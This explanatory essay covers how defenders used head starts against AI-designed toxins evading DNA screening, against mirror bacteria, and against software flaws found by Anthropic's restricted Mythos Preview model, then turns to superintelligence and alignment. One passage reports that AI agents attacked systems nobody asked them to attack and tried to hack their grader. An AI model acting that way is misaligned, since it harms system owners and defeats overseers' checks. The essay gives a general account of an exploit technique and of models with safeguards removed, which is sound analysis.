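People who discover a new danger may not want to exploit it, and in two recent cases in biology, scientists tried to remove the danger before anyone did. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that software that screens DNA orders often missed hazardous proteins redesigned by AI, and they helped fix it. A year later a group of biologists concluded that no defence against mirror bacteria would be good enough, and asked everyone not to make them.

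### The flaw in DNA screening

Laboratories that want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known hazards. AI design tools, which chemists use to develop medicines, can produce proteins that may work like natural ones without closely resembling them.

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available tools to generate thousands of altered versions of one toxin, only on a computer, and asked two large DNA companies to check whether their screening software would catch them. It missed nearly all of them. A White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a software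 weakness that defenders do not yet know about.

The team then grew to include screening companies and biosecurity groups, and repeated the test with 72 hazardous proteins and more than 70,000 altered versions. They used computer predictions to estimate which versions were most likely to still work, without making any of the proteins.

The software's performance varied widely. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one program flagged only about 23 per cent of the altered versions before upgrades, which raised the average across programs to 72 per cent. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, give a final average of 97 per cent, but they count only the versions most likely to work. The second figure matters more, because a protein that doesn't work is harmless even if the software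 misses it, but the software still misses 3 per cent of the more worrying versions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw |
| One to two weeks later | The main screening programs have a first patch |
| About July 2024 | The team tells the DNA companies' international consortium |
| December 2024 | A first paper appears without the sensitive details |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full study |

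The figure for the speed of the first patch comes from Wittmann's recollection in a Microsoft Research podcast. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz instead describes ten months of confidential work. Wittmann was probably thinking of the patch for the first toxin. The team still had to test whether it worked for other proteins, improve it and get it to companies around the world, so ten months is the better estimate of how long the defence took.

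The length of Microsoft's lead is unknown. Anyone could download the same design tools, so Microsoft was ahead only in noticing what they could do. But an attacker who had also noticed might not have been able to exploit the flaw. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made altered versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. They found that a version could have the right predicted shape and still not work, and concluded that AI could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The repair therefore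 probably came before an attack was practical, though the experiments tested tools from 2025 and earlier.

### Why the repair was quick

The repair needed far fewer people to cooperate than the Windows patch that could have stopped WannaCry, because a few software makers and DNA companies could improve screening for all their customers at once. The companies already had a forum for this, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with more than 40 members in ten countries. They could also install the defence without revealing the flaw, as IBM did when it strengthened DES. A protein design on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes the protein, so DNA orders are an obvious place for defenders to check.

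There may also have been very few attackers. James Diggans, a co-author of the study who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). He thought the number of people really trying to misuse DNA "may be very close to zero". The low number of referrals is reassuring, but it includes only orders that somebody found suspicious.

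The authors spent much longer deciding what to publish than making the repair. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, while others wanted to share nothing. The journal's reviewers asked for details the authors had held back. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, eventually took charge of the sensitive data and code, which are sorted into tiers by how much they could help an attacker. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee reviews each request and gives its reasons to anyone it refuses, who can then reply. Approved users sign an agreement. Microsoft gave the organisation an endowment to run the system permanently.

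This secrecy did much less harm than Britain's delay in using radar-jamming foil, because the companies could protect themselves while the details were kept from the public. But it makes the repair harder for outsiders to check.

### What the repair leaves uncovered

The patch works because most AI-designed proteins still partly resemble natural ones. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author, thinks "the clock is ticking" on that approach. As AI gets better at designing proteins for a chosen purpose, screeners will have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is much harder than recognising a relative of a known one. Diggans wants to repeat the study every six months, because its design tools were already two years old when it was published. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the work but wondered which weaknesses nobody had found yet.

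Even a perfect patch works only if companies use it, and Ticong notes that some sellers do not screen at all. On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a policy that will require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027, four years after Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw.

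Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress, but he doubts that NIST, which must do much of the work, will get enough money. The policy also does not bind researchers without federal funding. NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress can close this gap with existing text. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for companies that sell to American laboratories, but the policy gives others little reason to change.

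### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to change at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

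In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Several of the 38 authors had hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They published their evidence in a separate 299-page technical report.

The researchers worried mainly that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells inspect, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The researchers stressed their uncertainty, but they could not rule out deadly infections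 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The 38 authors estimated that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38, thought it was probably quite far off, but added, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" Some governments had already paid for early work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells.

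Researchers could use a decade of design-ahead to develop mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. Adamala and colleagues judged that these would be very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems. Nobody could deliver the countermeasures to every forest, field and sea, and the bacteria would keep evolving as they spread. The countermeasures might protect some people and places, but the rest of the living world would remain exposed indefinitely.

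The paper also rejected making the organism depend on a synthetic nutrient as a safeguard, as Drexler had proposed for replicators. Evolution or human error could defeat it. Even if it held, others could learn from the first mirror bacterium how to build one without the safeguard.

The screening team had much less time than the mirror-life group but a far easier job. It had to improve an existing defence at a limited number of companies, whereas the mirror-life group would have had to protect almost everything alive.

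### How long vaccines take

The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed against a new disease, and they show that design can be a small part of the time it takes to build a defence.

| Event | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and American government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
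| First volunteer receives it in a trial | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half of the world's people have had at least one dose of some vaccine | about November 2021 | about 660 |

Faster design could have saved Moderna at most two days in developing its COVID-19 vaccine. Nearly all the rest of the time went on testing, manufacturing and distribution. When half the world's population had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, only about one in twenty people in low-income countries had received one.

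The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. It depends on scientists developing and testing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, then adapting one when a new member of the family appears. For COVID-19, 100 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published would have been 20 April 2020, more than seven months before the first vaccine was actually authorised. The virus had reached most countries by then, but a vaccine would still have come before most of the deaths.

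The Omicron variant spread even faster. South Africa reported it on 24 November 2021, and about a month later it caused more than half of new infections in the United States. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would have arrived on 4 March 2022, after the American wave had peaked in January. Britain authorised the first vaccine adapted to Omicron on 15 August, 264 days after the report. That was too late for the wave that had prompted it, and a later form of the variant had already replaced the one the vaccine was designed for. The original vaccines still prevented many severe illnesses.

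Vaccines might do even less against mirror bacteria, because they work by training the immune system, which may respond poorly to mirror molecules. No one could vaccinate wild plants either.

### Defences against unknown germs

Air cleaning and protective masks work without anyone knowing which germ is in the air, so people can install or stockpile them before an attack. Epidemiologists often estimate the risk of catching an airborne disease indoors with the Wells-Riley equation:

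P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected, I the number of infectious people there, q the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t the time spent in the room and Q the flow of clean air. Only q depends on the disease. Cleaning the air raises Q, and wearing a mask has the same effect as lowering p because the wearer breathes in fewer germs.

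Suppose, using invented figures, that a long meeting with one infectious person carries a 20 per cent risk of infection. Supplying six times as much clean air alone cuts the risk to 3.7 per cent. A well-fitted mask that removes nine-tenths of the germs alone cuts it to 2.2 per cent, and using both cuts it to about 0.4 per cent. The filter material of an American N95 mask must stop at least 95 per cent of test particles, but air leaks round the edges, so workplace rules assume only a tenfold reduction for a mask that fits properly.

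These defences have a very short defence time once they are in place, because nobody has to identify the germ, design a remedy or run a trial. Getting them into place is harder. Governments would have to pay for filters in millions of buildings and for masks that may sit in warehouses for years. People would have to wear the masks before they knew how bad the disease was, and would still take them off to eat and sleep.

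A filter should catch mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones, because it traps particles whatever the handedness of their molecules. That could keep many people alive for a time, but bacteria can also enter the body through the gut or broken skin, and masks would not save crops or the animals that people depend on. Against an ordinary airborne disease, the same equipment could protect people for most of the time before a vaccine arrived. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening only one tool among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

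### The choice not to build

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research with that aim and funders not to pay for it, and they proposed controls on some of the materials it would need. They did not want new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules. These molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as medicines, and chemists can make them without mirror bacteria.

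Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria than it was with the atomic bomb, because a country that gave them up would lose little, and one that released them could not expect to protect its own people. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, treats their creation by any country, rival or ally, as a global danger. RAND considers secrecy impractical and destabilising, and wants the United States to work with China from the start. An agreement among allies alone could make outsiders suspect a secret programme and begin their own.

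Scientific bodies have mostly offered advice, and none of it binds laboratories. The American National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that distinguished work on mirror molecules from creating self-sufficient mirror cells, but it is not a consensus report. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences if mirror cells spread, and that researchers and regulators met in Singapore in September. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist and another of the 38 authors, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. It has been harder to agree on where permitted research should stop.

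The doubts concern both how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and where to draw that line. British government advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to KZ24. If so, mirror bacteria might be much less harmful than the warning suggests. Nobody can settle the question completely without building one, but experiments with mirror molecules can test parts of it. Since the expected benefits of mirror bacteria are small, it seems reasonable to demand that evidence before anyone builds one. A rule that also stopped work on mirror medicines would be harder to justify.

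The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warns that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer. A ban would have to keep working as building mirror bacteria became cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that once mirror bacteria become possible there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody builds them. The chance over fifty years is then 39 per cent. If controls cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the fifty-year chance falls to 5 per cent. Adamala and colleagues suggested open, international research on detection and on limited countermeasures in case prevention fails, provided that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors in doing so.

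## AI that finds software flaws and the 2026 head start for defenders

In 2026 Anthropic tried something close to what Drexler had hoped his "leading force" would do. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model to the public but would give it to selected defenders, so that they could repair the most important software before attackers had anything similar. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that defending the world's computers might take years and that AI would probably advance substantially within months, so by its own estimates the defences were likely to take longer to build than its lead would last.

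### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker has to find a mistake in a program and then work out how to use it, which can be much harder. Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java programming system that the research firm Calif made public in November, shows why. A malformed piece of data makes one of Java's decoding routines write 64 bytes into memory where it should write two at most. The attacker cannot choose those bytes, so the flaw seems to do little more than corrupt some data. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Calif used them to change the recorded length of a neighbouring block of data. Calif could then read and alter memory that should have been out of reach, and eventually run its own programs on the server.

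A model like Mythos Preview does both jobs much as a person would. It reads the code, picks out likely mistakes, runs the program on inputs meant to trigger them and checks the results. Anthropic gave three examples at the launch. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a computer running it just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

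Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was two or three months ahead of that trend.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

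Results from curl, a data transfer tool, give some support to that suspicion. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. His verdict is fair for curl but is weaker evidence about other software, because a program searched so thoroughly has few flaws left for any model to find.

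If many people could already find flaws with AI, then Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to turn them into attacks.

### Who got the model

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Including software makers made sense, since one repair to Windows protects everyone who installs the repair.

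But few of the first partners came from power, water, health care or communications. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, partly to fill those gaps. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic had reached about 200 organisations by then, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

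Being left out probably mattered less to hospitals than to smaller software companies. As WannaCry showed, a hospital relies on Microsoft to find the flaws in Windows and on its own staff to install the patches, and a better flaw-finder does little to help staff install them. But a small company that sells clinic-management software had to search its own code with weaker tools. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and qualifying security professionals can apply.

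### Where the repairs pile up

A flaw goes through several stages before anyone is safer. The model finds a possible flaw, a person checks that it is real, and somebody reports it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a patch, and users then have to install it.

By 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical, so the model was better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported. A serious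 flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws of every severity. The table's May figures for reports and patches come from a copy that Alan Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
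| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reports with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. It would probably take less time than that, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic does not hear about every fix.

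Anthropic says human checking limits the pace most. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them. Yet only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms could not write reports fast enough.

Anthropic has tried to avoid the delay by sending 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at their request. The maintainers, who are already short of time, then have to do the checking themselves. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

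Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these results. He counts the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and in November he found only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Over the same two months the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, many of them duplicates. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes may be higher because it includes those that maintainers released without a public notice. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small part of what the model found. Garrity also doubts the 94.2 per cent rate, with some reason. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that rate to include duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix.

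Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. These companies have paid staff who know the code and can release a patch without asking anyone else.

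AI can also write patches, but this helps with only one stage of the process. Chainguard, a company that sells secured open-source software, says it has produced more than 2,000 patches from over 40,000 findings. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), an article for The Hacker News, the company says that writing the fixes was never the bottleneck and that disclosing them responsibly at that scale was harder.

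### Patches that nobody installs

Nobody knows how many users have installed the 629 patches. Chainguard found that a large share of the flaws affect only old versions of programs. The maintainers had fixed the current version, sometimes years earlier, without issuing a warning, and organisations were still running the old one. Java4Shell is awkward to patch because Java is often packed inside other software, so an organisation has to find and replace every copy.

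Delays in installing patches are now more dangerous. Attackers can compare the old program with the patched one to find the flaw, then write an exploit that works on anyone who has not updated. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in one of Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in November Google found at least one group of attackers that could turn a new patch into a working attack without human help. The British hospitals that WannaCry hit had gone 59 days without installing the patch for the flaw it used. An organisation that slow would now be exposed to automated attacks for nearly all of that time.

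A head start in finding flaws can therefore leave some people worse off for a while. Attackers can study a published patch to learn how to break into machines that haven't installed it. If defenders publish a thousand patches in a month, people who install them are safer, but those who don't are more exposed. Attackers will probably never use most of these flaws, since only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 had reached the American government's list of exploited flaws by mid-November. An overworked administrator can start with that list, though a flaw is added only after someone has used it in an attack.

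Patching faster also has risks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers do, because a defender who breaks a working system harms the business he is protecting. This caution slows defence, and a better model would not necessarily remove the need for it.

### How long the lead lasted

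In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, expected it to take three to five months. Neither forecast is easy to judge, because rivals caught up in some abilities before others, and the public got models with those abilities partly blocked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
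|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 comes close to an early version of Mythos Preview in cyber tests |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that refuses cybersecurity tasks |
| June | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matches closed models from the previous winter |
| July | Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completes a simulated network attack |
| Early December | British testers report that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are far ahead of Mythos Preview |

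OpenAI was never far behind Anthropic. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons showed GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview because they used an early version of Anthropic's model, or tests on which both models got nearly full marks. The version that the Glasswing partners received was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

OpenAI's later models overtook Mythos Preview. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The result shows a large gap between GPT-5.6 and its successors, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 had already matched Mythos Preview. AISI published it six months after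 Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months, so for OpenAI at least, the short end of that range was about right or slightly too long.

These rivals are not hostile, and their public models have safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. Fable 5 shows how much safeguards can delay public access to an ability. Anthropic released the same underlying model on 9 June but sent cybersecurity questions to a weaker one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that within weeks the American government had restricted Fable 5 to citizens and Anthropic had suspended it. GLM-5.2 came out the next day, and anyone could download it.

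Open-weight models are a better measure of what attackers can get, because nobody can withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between the best open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from February 2026. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025.

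If the same gap had applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of equal ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been unusually large jumps. Tests of Kimi K3 in July support that caution. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent to GLM-5.2's 24, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but it never managed to run arbitrary code in 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best closed models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

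Attackers who depended on open models still had much weaker tools than Mythos Preview in late July, more than three and a half months after its launch. It is harder to tell whether, or when, other attackers caught up, because a government may have a secret model of its own and criminals can buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

Even when a model stays restricted, the flaws it finds may not stay secret. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen AI tools find several flaws that a different researcher then found independently. It now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. If all 4,458 reports without a known patch were correct, and attackers had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of finding each flaw in a given month, they would find about 45 in the first month.

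Researchers who agree to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready are also finding this harder. In late October governments and companies rushed to deal with two critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The language was evidently PHP, whose developers had to release a fix early, that month or soon after, because details had leaked. Details of Java4Shell also leaked on 17 November, and developers released fixes that afternoon.

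### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined free security-testing programs, such as ARTEX and Cairn, with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Some attacks broke into organisations' systems and others put services out of action.

Most of these attacks do not seem to have needed the abilities that Anthropic had withheld. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that the tools were exploiting default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak connections between programs, rather than new software flaws or known, unpatched ones. The centre expected AI-run defences to become the best answer eventually, but it told organisations to put basic security first because those defences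 will take time to mature.

The change was in how fast and cheaply attackers could try things. The centre warned that weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now come to light within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with a leading Claude model from the previous winter, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but for the price of one Claude run an attacker could try it on about 70 different targets. Some criminals found more victims than they could handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that one American company offered to pay a ransom and was told that the criminals were too busy.

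Glasswing could have done little about this, since patching Windows does not change a password left on its default setting. Withholding the best model also does not help much when a weaker one is good enough.

A few cases look more like what Anthropic had feared. The group that Google found turning patches into attacks was automating exploit-writing, the skill in which Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead, though the flaws it used were already public. Google also reported that a spying group with suspected links to China had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, a program for managing servers, since at least early September. Broadcom, which makes vCenter, released a fix more than two months later. Broadcom had been a Glasswing partner since April, but five months with the model had not been enough to close the flaw. The spies may have found it without AI, as such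 groups have done for decades.

### What the head start bought

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the whole thing a marketing stunt. That is too harsh, because the model was far ahead at writing exploits and the partners fixed many flaws. But Anthropic benefited from the publicity, and it chose which results to announce.

The head start probably helped large software companies most, since they had the staff to use it. They fixed thousands of flaws while open models were still poor at exploiting them. The head start helped open-source projects less, and most of the findings there still need to be checked or fixed. Some of the repairs would have happened anyway, because GPT-5.5 was also available that spring. Palo Alto Networks credited both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for its results.

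The number of patches is a poor guide to the harm prevented. About 1 in 475 of the flaws catalogued in 2026 reached the American list of exploited flaws, so if the 629 patched open-source flaws were typical, attackers would have used only one or two of them. But these flaws were probably more dangerous than average, because Anthropic concentrated on serious ones in important programs. Attackers might also have used far more of them if they had had an unrestricted Mythos Preview to write the exploits. And a single flaw can do enormous damage, as EternalBlue did, so the same number of patches could have prevented a disaster of that size or none at all.

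Records of attacks do not settle the matter either. VulnCheck's Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws had not grown in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, although the number of known flaws had risen sharply. Anthropic could explain this by saying that restricting the model kept attackers from exploiting the new flaws, while its critics could say that the danger was never as great as the company claimed.

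The launch of GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without the restriction. No catastrophe followed, but GPT-5.5, though fairly similar, was weaker at writing exploits and had its own safeguards. A better test would compare break-ins through the partners' software with break-ins through similar software whose makers had to wait for access. That would still be difficult, because Anthropic chose partners with unusually important software, which attackers also tend to target.

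## Whether the first developer of superintelligent AI would have time

Superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet, would be vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Claude Mythos Preview stood out for its skill at attacking and defending software, but a superintelligent system could help design almost any weapon or defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation".

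The first developer of superintelligent AI could use it to design defences much faster, as Drexler hoped when he imagined machines doing a million years of engineering in one year. Rivals would get the same help designing weapons once they caught up. The leader would also have to make its own system safe first, because an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, may pursue aims that its makers never intended. Researchers call the work of preventing this *alignment*.

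Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a small example of the problem from the same year, in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that nobody was hurt and that his own company has had similar but milder incidents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

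Time spent on alignment uses up part of the lead. A company that is seven months ahead and spends five months making its system safe has two months left for everything else, unless it can do both at once.

### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the speed of change

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, depends mainly on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, two independent projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time. If it takes decades, many projects will probably be going through it at once. If it takes months or a few years, there could be one project or several.

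Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If the transition takes one month, the leader finishes five months before its nearest rival starts. If it takes five years, the rival starts when the leader is a tenth of the way through.

A fast transition favours the leader against its rivals, but gives it very little time to check its own system. The leader may also take longer to dominate its rivals than this advantage suggests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish weapons that would subdue a rival but leave its nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that destroys its infrastructure, from weapons that would leave it unable to retaliate. Their examples of the second kind include ways to find every missile submarine and to shoot down every missile. These would probably need a great deal of new equipment at sea or in orbit, which would take time to build.

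### The case for a margin of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if the United States were a year or two ahead of China, it could use part of that lead to get safety right, but if it were only a month or two ahead, it would have to rush through the most dangerous period.

In essays published in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a careful company about to develop transformative AI. If the company waits too long, someone less careful will develop such a system, but if it deploys its own too early, it may cause a disaster itself. Karnofsky thought the company could use its head start to align its system and then use the system to make the world harder to attack, for instance by finding and fixing security holes. It could also help governments detect and deter dangerous projects.

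Amodei now makes the argument from inside a leading company. He thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers could have done only a little of this work earlier, because they needed fairly dangerous models to study.

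A leader may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that American policy seemed to assume a larger lead was always better. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, the leader should keep extending its lead rather than spend time on safety.

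Slowing down may shrink the leader's advantage less than Trump fears, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an example in which this learning gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. That seems plausible for delayed releases, but delays also keep new models from outside defenders, unless the company gives some of them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

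### Six months at ten times the speed

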